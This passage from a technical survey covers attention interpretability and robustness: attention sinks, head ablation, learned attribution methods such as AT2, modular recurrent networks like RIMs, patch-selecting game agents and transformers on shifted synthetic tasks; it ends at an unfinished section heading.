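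Gating complicates the reading of attention maps, even though maps without sinks look easier to read. A head can put a large weight on a word while its gate is near zero, so the word contributes almost nothing. In the version with the smallest sink, the average gate value was only 0.116. To estimate a word's contribution, a reader would need the gate, the attention weight and the value vector.

### Sinks that carry information

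Some sinks do pass something on. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, meaning that they give many positions the same useful vector. The weights look alike in both cases, but the value vectors differ. Suppose a sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The length of the sink's value vector v then has an upper limit:

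‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε and δ at 0.05 and V at 1, a sink that keeps a head's output close to zero must have a value vector no longer than 0.105. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

Fesser and colleagues found both silencing and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2-G, a transformer that processes images as a grid of patches. The silencing sinks were mostly in early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcasting sinks were in deeper layers. Setting a silencing sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted that representation. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution had a larger effect than removing a silencing sink's.

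In their experiments, gating eliminated the silencing sinks but produced more broadcasting sinks. A large weight on one patch can therefore mean that the head is idle, or that the patch supplies a vector every position uses. Neither implies that the patch's content is relevant. All these tests used vision models, so the proportions of the two kinds of sink may differ in language models.

### Removing heads

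Removing an attention head can show whether it matters, which its attention weights do not reveal. In 2019, Michel and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. According to a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, most of the 144 heads in BERT contributed little, and some of the heads with the highest average weights were dispensable. One explanation is that an idle head can put nearly all its weight on a single token, called a sink, and add nothing to the output.

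In the same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a trainable on-off switch and penalised the model for keeping heads on. They too found that a model could lose most of its heads without a severe drop in performance.

A head may be useful even if removing it has little effect. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may greatly degrade the output. Testing every pair of BERT's heads would take 10,296 runs, compared with 144 for testing each head alone. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers inputs unlike those in training, so some researchers replace the output with its average over a dataset instead.

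Later work looked for heads with identifiable functions. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", which makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. This works because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding word to each position, so the query for the second "Ada" matches the key for "Lovelace". A retrieval head copies information from the context into the answer.

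When a head seems to have a specific function, an experimenter can predict which ability removing it should impair, then compare the damage with that from removing random heads. The alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found in models performing translation passed this test.

### Learning which heads to read

If only some heads are informative, an average over all of them is a poor guide, but a weighted combination might be a good one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that uses ablation to find the right combination.

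The first step is to divide the context into n sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. In a list v, vᵢ is 1 if source i stays and 0 if the experimenter removes it. Running the model on the remaining sources gives f(v), the probability that it would still produce the same response.

An earlier method fits a separate regression for each response. It removes random sets of sources, typically half of them at a time, and finds the scores wᵢ whose sum over the remaining sources best predicts f(v), after a transformation of the probabilities. Each wᵢ estimates the influence of one source. The method works well but needs at least 32 extra model runs per response.

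AT2 instead computes each source's score from attention weights that the model produces anyway:

wᵢ = Σₕ θₕAₕ(i)

Aₕ(i) is the weight that head h puts on source i, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θₕ sets how much that head counts, and it is the same for every text. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed 32 random sets of tokens from each, and adjusted θ to make the predicted effects correlate as closely as possible with the measured ones. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once.

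Suppose source A acts as a sink for one head, which gives sources A, B and C weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A second head, which copies facts, gives them 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Averaging the two heads gives 0.50, 0.43 and 0.08, so A seems most important. If ablations show that only B matters, training will move the first head's coefficient towards zero, and B will get the highest score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. The first removes the five highest-scoring sources and measures how much the log-probability of the response falls. The second, the linear datamodeling score, removes many random sets of sources and checks whether the sets' summed scores correctly rank the effects of removing them, with 1 for a perfect ranking. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarizing and answering questions about a given text, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1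 on the link between its written reasoning and its answers.

AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention. It performed about as well as per-example regression with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. In one case, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals from a report on an American football game. AT2 and the regression with 256 ablations both gave high scores to tokens related to that statement, whereas averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

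Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one run of the model. After about 2,000 responses, it has used less computation in total, including training, than a regression that uses 32 runs per response. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, although that set also consisted of summaries, information extraction and question answering.

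Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used the scores to shorten the input. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, of which two are relevant and most of the others are distractors. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than pruning by averaged attention or by regression with 32 ablations. The model's own weighting had therefore not fully filtered out the distractors, even though some of its heads contained the information needed to discard them.

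Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores interactions between tokens. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, so the outcome is 1 if at least one remains and 0 if both are removed. The best additive fit gives each sentence a score of 0.5 and predicts that removing one will lower the outcome by 0.5, but the outcome does not change. Per-example regression also adds up scores, so it has the same flaw and comparing the two methods cannot reveal the error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention weights reflect evidence for every word the model is considering. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the weights cover both, although only one appears in the response.

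### Models that reason over images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) extends the approach to models that write long chains of reasoning about an image. A separate vision model groups the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. The method hides regions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity in every head and layer, and learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of four models, averaged over five kinds of task.

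| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

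Random scores probably reach 0.31 instead of 0 because any positive scores add up to more when more regions remain. Averaged attention is therefore only slightly better than chance. The learned coefficients match the slow methods in about a hundredth of the time. For the other three models, the learned coefficients scored 0.70 and averaged attention scored 0.40 or 0.41.

The coefficients are sensitive to distribution shift. When Kang and colleagues trained them for Qwen3-VL on one kind of task, the score was 0.70 to 0.74 on that kind and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture restored it to between 0.69 and 0.75. The heads that matter apparently differ somewhat between tasks such as geometry problems and scanned documents.

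The estimates also became less reliable when the reasoning went wrong. The match between predicted and measured effects stayed steady in chains that ended in a correct answer, but fell about a fifth of the way through incorrect chains. The estimator was trained only on examples from correct answers, so failed reasoning was outside its training distribution. Users would most want a reliable explanation when reasoning fails, although the drop itself can serve as an early warning.

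### Gaps the model knows from training

AT2 and its extension treat the measured effect of an ablation as ground truth. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the model's training must have included inputs altered in the same way (validity). A model that has never processed text with gaps may react to the unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of a particular word.

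AT2's tests measure how well its scores agree with the effects of removing parts of the input. This agreement does not establish that the scores are valid, because ordinary language models learn to predict the next word of intact text and may behave differently when parts are missing. The concern is greatest during AT2's training, which removes about half of all tokens at random and leaves text that is barely language. Removing a whole sentence or passage leaves more normal text. The HotpotQA result is more reliable still, because a prompt with fewer passages is an ordinary prompt and correct answers measure the benefit directly.

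Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built the condition into a model called Steerling-8B. They trained it by replacing a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a special mask token and having it restore the originals. The mask is therefore familiar to the model as a sign that a position holds no information. To score an input token, their method moves its vector in small steps from the mask's vector to the token's own and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. Fine-tuning a model on masked inputs can also satisfy the condition.

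Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its familiarity with gaps in the input removes one objection to its input scores, but does not guarantee that the scores predict the effect of masking. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures as the model grows, all of which concern its internal concepts.

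The validity condition matters especially for tests of robustness. If a researcher removes words from unfamiliar text to test whether a head still selects the right inputs, the altered text combines two distribution shifts, the unfamiliar content and the gaps, and either could cause a change in the model's output.

### Why a head attends where it does

Ablation shows which heads and inputs matter on the texts tested. Predicting what a head will do with different text requires knowing which properties of a token give it a high attention score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing body of work on this question.

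The score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into parts. Write the query as its average over many texts plus a part specific to this token, q = q̄ + q′, and the key likewise as k = k̄ + k′. Then

q·k = q̄·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k̄ + q′·k′

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses this split to interpret individual heads. The first term reflects position, such as a preference for the last few tokens. The second shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query, and the last shows which specific query-key pairs match. If the four terms of a score of 6 are 1, 4, 0 and 1, most of the score comes from the key alone, and the head would favour that token for almost any query.

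A finer analysis breaks queries and keys into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to recognisable properties. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces one head's attention from the eighth position of a sentence to the fifth. The key at the fifth position scored high because of its features for largeness and for opposites.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with rules of the form "if the query has this feature and the key has that one, the head attends". These rules assume one feature in the query and one in the key, but with 50 active features per token, an attention score can depend on 2,500 feature pairs, some raising it and others lowering it. The features that determine where a head attends can also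 differ from the features it passes on.

This work is directly relevant when a marker and the true cause always occur together in training. Two heads can then have identical attention weights and ablation effects on the training data, one by matching the marker and the other by matching the cause. Splitting their scores into features could distinguish the heads before the marker and the cause stop occurring together.

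## Networks built to select inputs, tested on altered tasks

The experiments so far tested selection in networks that researchers had built for other purposes. Other researchers designed a network around the robustness claim that if a network attends only to relevant inputs, changes to the other inputs should not affect it.

If a network computes its output only from a selected set of input elements, its output is guaranteed to stay the same under a shift that changes only unselected elements, provided the network still selects the same set. Softmax attention alone does not provide this guarantee, because every input with a finite score keeps some weight. Even in a network that does discard unselected elements, the shift can change the selection, because the part of the network that selects usually processes the whole input, including whatever changed.

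A related argument comes from research on causality. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes the assumption that the processes generating the data are independent, so one can change without changing the others. A network with a separate module for each process could then keep most of its modules unchanged when one process changes.

### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a recurrent network on this idea. They give the example of two balls that move separately except when they collide. In an ordinary recurrent network, every part of the hidden state can influence every other part. To keep k processes fully separate, it would have to learn to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is 83 percent for six processes. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) instead divide the hidden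 state among modules from the start. Each module is a small recurrent network with its own parameters. At every time step, the network does four things:

1. Each module computes a query from its own hidden state. The keys and values come from the current input, to which the network adds a null input, a row of zeros. Softmax divides each module's weight between the real input and the null input.
2. The network activates the k modules with the least weight on the null input.
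3. Each active module updates its hidden state using what it read from the input. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all modules through a second attention step and add the result to their own states.

Suppose four modules score the real input 2, 1, 0 and −1, and each scores the null input 0. Their weights on the real input are then 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If k is 2, the two modules with the highest weights update and the other two skip the step. Because k is fixed, two modules update even when nothing in the input is relevant.

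In some tasks, each time step supplies a single element, such as one pixel, so the attention can choose only between that element and the null input. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *RigLSTM* that all modules receive the same vector, multiplied by different numbers. For such tasks, the attention controls which parts of the memory change.

### Longer blanks and larger digits

In the copying task, the network receives ten random digits from 0 to 8, then a stretch of blanks, then a signal to reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200. The loss is based on the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A loss of 0 is perfect, and giving all nine digits equal probability yields 2.20.

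In the other task, the network had to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, reading each image one pixel at a time. Training images had 14 × 14 pixels (196 steps), and the largest test images had 24 × 24 (576 steps). Goyal and colleagues expected the modules that store the digit to stay inactive while the network read the empty regions of an image. The table shows the loss for copying and the accuracy in percent for digits.

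| Network | Copying, 200 blanks | Digits, 16 × 16 | Digits, 19 × 19 | Digits, 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 0.00 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | – | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, all 6 active | – | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 300 units | 4.32 | 86.8 | 42.3 | 25.2 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 0.13 | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
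| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Every network in the table copied perfectly after 50 blanks. After 200, the LSTMs did worse than guessing, while RIMs with two, three or four of six modules active made no measurable error. The relational memory core, a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information through attention at every step, did almost as well as these RIMs.

On digits, the best RIMs had a large lead at 19 × 19, but they still lost 52 points between 16 × 16 and 24 × 24. With five modules active, RIMs scored below the larger LSTM at 19 × 19, and they did better with all six active. Robustness therefore did not improve steadily as the number of active modules fell, although each score averages only three runs, so chance may explain part of this pattern. The three settings differ by 4.5 points at 16 × 16 and by 30 at 19 × 19, so scores close to the training conditions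 are a poor guide to choosing k.

### More balls and unfamiliar objects

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to predict videos of bouncing balls. After training on four balls, RIMs predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. They also did better when trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. Enlarging the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely changed the gap.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own implementation because the original code for this task was not public. The table gives the prediction error (lower is better) for the best of five runs. In the "curtain" videos, a rectangle hides part of the scene.

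| Training videos | Test videos | RIMs | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 balls | 4 balls | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| 4 balls | 6–8 balls | 57.1 | 72.8 |
| 4 balls | Curtain | 34.8 | 44.0 |
| 6–8 balls | 6–8 balls | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| 6–8 balls | 4 balls | 44.3 | 54.5 |
| 6–8 balls | Curtain | 33.7 | 51.7 |

The lower half of the table is more informative because the LSTM predicted better than RIMs under its training conditions but worse after both shifts. RIMs' advantage after the shifts therefore does not just reflect a better starting level.

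To find out what the modules attend to, Goyal and colleagues gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the image and let four be active at a time. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained balls. This correlation weakened as the predictions improved. They suggest that a network that can predict a ball's path need not attend to it constantly. If so, how closely such a network's attention matches the places a human would mark is a poor measure of how well it works.

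The most direct test of whether networks ignore irrelevant inputs used a grid world in which an agent must fetch a particular object among distractors. With distractors familiar from training, RIMs performed perfectly and an LSTM struggled. With new kinds of distractor, RIMs were no longer perfect but still did far better than the LSTM. The LSTM's poor performance on familiar distractors makes it difficult to compare the two models' robustness, and RIMs lost some performance even though the object to fetch had not changed.

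### Attention, sparsity or memory

RIMs differ from an LSTM in several ways, so Goyal and colleagues tested versions with parts of the design removed. On the copying task, modules that could not communicate often failed even at the training length. Without input attention, and with every module updating at every step, a model with six modules had a loss of 0.7 after 200 blanks.

A single module without input attention had a loss of 0.2, compared with 3.56 for the larger LSTM. This module has no others to compete with or read from, but unlike an LSTM, it can attend to its own state and add the result back. The comparison is imperfect because the module was somewhat smaller than the LSTM and Goyal and colleagues trained it for fewer epochs. Still, most of the improvement on this task does not seem to require selection. With nine modules, competition removed the remaining error, as the loss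 was 0.00 when four or five were active and 0.24 when all nine were.

Memory is a likely reason. If a network kept 99 percent of a stored value at each step, it would have 61 percent left after 50 steps and 13 percent after 200. A module that stays inactive throughout the blanks keeps the whole value.

An imitation task gives better evidence about distribution shift. Goyal and colleagues trained the networks on images to copy an expert controlling a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, and then disturbed the robot's joints.

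| Network | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, disturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 | 54% |
| RIMs, 3 of 6 modules active | 5,300 | 3,800 | 28% |
| RIMs, all 6 active | 5,500 | 2,700 | 51% |
| RIMs without input attention | 5,400 | 3,200 | 41% |

All four networks started at almost the same level, so their drops can be compared. RIMs that had input attention but kept all modules active lost nearly as much as the LSTM. Attention weights alone therefore helped little, and the benefit appeared when attention also decided which modules stayed unchanged. The network without input attention did better than the one with all modules active, so the effects of the parts are not additive.

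On Atari video games, Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a reinforcement learning agent with their network. Scores rose in most games, for example from 26,320 to 230,324 in Demon Attack, but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in Kangaroo. Without input attention, the gains shrank but the agent still beat the LSTM. The agents were not tested on altered games, so the higher scores may reflect faster learning rather than robustness. In a preliminary test, features the network learned on three games helped on 9 of 12 others, while the LSTM's helped on 3.

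Wang and colleagues provide another way to separate the causes. Their RigLSTM also activates a subset of modules, but each module selects its own features of the input. They trained variants on the 14 × 14 digits and tested them on larger ones.

| RigLSTM variant | Accuracy at 19 × 19 | Accuracy at 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 5 of 6 modules active | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| All modules active | 77.1% | 54.0% |
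| Randomly chosen modules active | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| All input features, no selection | 71.4% | 50.6% |
| Softmax weights on input features | 73.3% | 54.0% |
| Same input for every module | 55.3% | 35.8% |

Activating modules at random still gave 73.3 percent at 19 × 19, about the same as the best RIMs and 21 points above the larger LSTM. Choosing modules by relevance added about 7 points. Performance fell most when every module received the same version of the input. Most of the robustness here therefore came from having separate modules with separate views of the input, and a smaller part came from selecting among them. Hard selection of features also did better than softmax weighting.

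The transformer also uses attention, yet it trailed RIMs on copying and on enlarged digits. Its attention averages over positions in the sequence, while the attention in RIMs protects parts of a memory from being overwritten, so evidence for one kind of attention is not evidence for the other. The lead of RIMs over the transformer also depends on the data. When Wang and colleagues trained both on colour photographs from CIFAR-10 at 16 × 16 pixels, the transformer scored higher on larger images, with 58.5 percent against 56.9 for RIMs at 19 × 19, and 43.6 against 40.1 at 32 × 32.

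### Modules that do not specialise

The argument for modular networks assumes that each module takes over one process. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on data with known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers x₁ and x₂ and a label c that names the rule, and the answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

When there are as many modules as rules, the ideal network uses a different module for each rule. Mittal and colleagues compared a single large network, a modular network that chooses modules using the whole input, a modular network that chooses them using only c, and a modular network in which the experimenters assigned a module to each rule. They trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules, using feedforward, recurrent and attention modules. To create a shift, they increased the spread of the input numbers or changed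 the sequence length.

The networks with assigned modules performed best most often, both before and after the shift, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules, so ideal specialisation helps. The modular networks that learned the assignment beat the single large network, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the single network was sometimes better.

Mittal and colleagues measured one kind of failure, collapse, by how little the network uses its least active module:

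C = 1 − R · min p(m)

Here R is the number of modules and p(m) is module m's average share of the activation. If four modules each have a share of 0.25, C is 0. If one of them is never active, C is 1, and some other module must handle more than one rule. They also measured how far the activations were from a one-to-one match between modules and rules. Both problems grew with the number of rules.

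Even the networks that chose modules from c alone did not reliably find the one-to-one match. The label they needed was explicit, and every training step used fresh data, so neither distractors nor a shortage of examples can explain the failure. Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings for all models, so better settings might reduce the failure. It would also be hard to detect in real data, where nobody knows the rules.

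*Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the inventors of RIMs, shows how the selection can fail. The researchers trained agents in a small room to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, then tested them in larger rooms without further training. In the largest, ordinary RIMs succeeded in 2 percent of attempts, compared with 19 percent for an LSTM and 47 percent for a new version of RIMs.

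The new version updates the parameters of the active modules often, over short stretches of experience, and the attention parameters less often, over stretches four times as long. Swapping these schedules worked less well, and so did just lowering the learning rate of the attention parameters. Madan and colleagues suggest that the matching of modules to inputs is more stable than the details each module has to learn. Separate training loops also helped the LSTM, so part of the gain does not depend on modules.

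The selected modules had a strong causal effect on the trained agent's performance. With all three active modules working, the agent needed 192 frames to complete 20 episodes. Switching off one at random raised this to 243, and switching off two raised it to 2,179.

Lamb, He and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*, put competing modules inside a transformer. When trained on images with a handwritten digit on the left and a photograph on the right, each of the two modules handled almost exactly one half. The benefits on real tasks were small. A speech-denoising model with competing modules scored 2.575 on recordings from an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 2.517 for an ordinary transformer, 2.503 for four modules without competition and 1.970 for the untreated recordings. The version without competition scored best on the training dataset,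 so competition helped only on the unfamiliar data. Results on language tasks were mixed.

Competition between modules can work well when the underlying interactions are distinct. *Compete and Compose* (2024) reports that its modules matched the true types of interaction between objects, even though they were trained without labels for those types. The modules also worked in new environments without further training, provided that the right one was picked for each situation.

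### An agent that sees ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, came closer to the exact guarantee. Their agent plays video games from 96 × 96 pixel images, cutting each into 529 overlapping patches. Self-attention gives each patch a set of weights over all the patches, which Tang and colleagues describe as the patch dividing one vote among them. The agent adds up the votes and keeps the ten patches with the most.

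The controller, a recurrent network with 16 units, receives only the positions of those ten patches, as 20 numbers. The colours and textures in the image can influence its actions only by changing which patches are selected. Choosing the top ten patches is not a smooth operation, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent's 3,667 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and moves towards the better ones.

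The agents were trained on a car-racing game and tested on versions that looked different. The table shows their average scores over 100 episodes. The world-model agent compresses each image into a code from which it could reconstruct that image. The next agent has the same architecture, but an evolutionary algorithm trains all of it to play the game. The last agent is trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

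| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model, evolved for the game | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

In a shooting game that requires dodging fireballs, the agent's score fell from 1,125 to 934 when the walls were higher and hardly changed when the floor had a new texture. The world model's score dropped by about three quarters in both cases. It had learned to encode whatever helps reconstruct an image, including features irrelevant to the game.

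These results show that a hard bottleneck can protect an agent, but they do not isolate attention as the cause, because the agents also differed in size, training method and what the controller received. The PPO agent, which has no such bottleneck, lost only 10 points in the red blob test. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods and left the important objects unaltered.

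The agent failed when the change affected which patches it selected. With a fake lane beside the road, it attended to the fake lane and drove there. When videos replaced the grass, it stopped in front of a cat in one of the videos. With random noise in the background, it selected only noise patches and its score fell to −58.

A new agent trained in the noisy environment still attended only to noise, yet it scored 452 with 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20. The controller could presumably infer from the positions of the noisy patches where the road was not. The selected patches were thus useful to the agent, although a person would have marked none of them as relevant.

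### Agents with moving backgrounds

Later work has focused on the backgrounds on which this agent failed. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists poor generalisation to new settings and heavy distraction as a weakness of attention-based agents in general, citing Tang, Nguyen and Ha. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with larger coherent regions, so the agent chooses among fewer, more meaningful elements.

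*MaDi* (2023) trains an agent to dim irrelevant pixels before the rest of the network receives the image. After training on clean images, the agent matched or beat the other methods when tested with videos playing in the background. But methods that randomly altered their training images generalised much better than those that did not, whether or not they used a mask. Some of the robustness therefore comes from varied training data, which also helps the agent learn which pixels to dim.

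In *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), robot-control agents learn to focus on one region of the image by comparing situations that led to high and low rewards. This helped among distractor objects, but those objects were also present during training, so the result concerns learning in clutter rather than robustness to distribution shift.

*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) changes the task instead of the distractors. Trained on one task, its attention mechanism learned to filter out a corrupted source of information, such as a noisy image, and it improved results just as much on four tasks it was not trained on. But the noise was equally strong in training and testing, so the mechanism had already learned what to ignore.

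The most recent of these agents, *TaskSense* (2026), did as well as DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent, on standard control tasks and much better when a random video frame filled the background at every step. On the half-cheetah, its attention focused on the legs. It was also trained to infer from successive images which action the agent had taken. Without that objective, its attention spread diffusely over the image.

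## Transformers on synthetic tasks whose inputs change after training

In a synthetic task, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the answers and so knows exactly which inputs are relevant, unlike in a game with a moving background, where nobody can list exactly which pixels the correct action depends on. The experimenter can also change one property of the data, such as the length of the input or the range of its numbers, without changing the rule. A model that has learned the rule should do as well as before. Because these tasks are far simpler than language, results on them are better evidence of how attention can fail than of how often it fails.

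### Counting instead of keeping track

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to imitate finite automata. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. In the parity automaton, the state is 0 or 1, the symbol 1 flips it and the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from state 0, the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

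A recurrent network can apply an automaton's rule once per symbol. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols, so it cannot apply the rule one symbol at a time in a single pass. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They proved that every finite automaton has one. The network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols.

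A transformer needs only one layer to compute parity. Equal attention weights give the share of 1s so far, and the network can get the number of 1s from that share. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately after attention, then determines whether the number is odd or even. Equal weights are correct because every symbol affects the answer.

Other automata require selecting the relevant inputs. In one, a marker moves left or right along a line of squares and cannot move past the wall at either end. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that located the marker's most recent contact with either wall, as their theoretical solution does.

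Transformers were trained on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of this length. The networks had seen at most a million of them, so they could not have memorised the answers.

The parity solution failed when the symbol frequencies changed. During training, half the symbols were 1s on average. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test moved away from a half, while an LSTM kept perfect accuracy. A training sequence rarely contains fewer than 35 1s or more than 65, but a test sequence where 80% of the symbols are 1s contains about 80. Liu and colleagues suspected that the feedforward part could not handle unfamiliar counts, and found that accuracy depended on how common a count had been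 in training.

Transformers also lost accuracy sharply on longer sequences, both for parity and for matching nested brackets, while the LSTM again made no errors. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that training covered every position used in the test, helped only partly. Recurrent networks do not always handle length better, though. LSTMs did worse than guessing on the copying task after a long stretch of blanks, whereas parity requires them to remember only one bit.

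Liu and colleagues remedied this by having the transformer output each state before computing the next and by biasing its attention toward recent tokens. With these changes, the transformer simulates the automaton one step at a time and keeps perfect accuracy under both shifts. Each step needs only the last state and the next symbol, however long the sequence is.

Other work adapts attention to the algorithm. In *Positional Attention*, Back De Luca and colleagues (2025) computed attention weights from positions alone and found that this works well on shifted data when the correct algorithm relies on position. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) builds on a form of attention that keeps a state for every pair of items and updates it through a third item. On a task where softmax attention fails, the resulting layer was still correct on inputs a thousand times as large as those in training.

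### Checking attention against a correct algorithm

*Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that checks attention as well as answers. Each task comes with a program that solves it step by step and records which earlier tokens each step depends on. When reversing a string, for example, the first output character depends only on the last input character. The original version has six tasks, and a July 2025 revision has five.

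Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on problems of the lengths seen in training and on longer ones. They combined the attention maps of all layers into one with attention rollout, then measured the share of attention on the needed tokens.

| Task | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, longer | Attention on needed tokens, familiar | Attention on needed tokens, longer |
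|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Long addition | 96.9% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Long multiplication | 86.0% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Flip-flop (tracking stored bits) | 100% | 99.2% | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Value assignment (translating symbols) | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Successor (counting upwards) | 100% | 65.7% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

Attention on the needed tokens fell in every task, but some of that fall could be because the model spread its attention over the extra tokens. Comparing correct and wrong answers within the longer problems partly avoids this. When reversing strings, the model put 4.6 percent of its attention on the needed tokens in correct answers and 2.4 percent in wrong ones. When counting upwards, it put 41.4 percent on them in correct answers and 36.9 percent in wrong ones.

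The flip-flop task showed the opposite pattern, with 19.5 percent in correct answers and 38.3 percent in wrong ones. The model made errors in only 0.8 percent of cases, so the 38.3 percent figure may rest on few examples. Both figures are higher than the overall average of 14.6 percent, so that average and the split by correctness cannot cover the same examples in the same way. Even so, a model may attend to the right token and still make an error.

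The share of attention on the needed tokens is also a poor predictor of accuracy across tasks. The model solved 86 percent of the familiar multiplication problems with 4.3 percent of its attention on those tokens, but under 2 percent of the longer addition problems with 7.8 percent on them. Spiegel and colleagues acknowledge that attention to irrelevant tokens does no harm if it barely changes the resulting vector, and that rollout leaves out the feedforward layers.

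The same architecture trained from scratch counted upwards perfectly at lengths seen in training but scored 0 percent on longer problems, where the fine-tuned model scored 65.7 percent.

### One large number that takes all the weight

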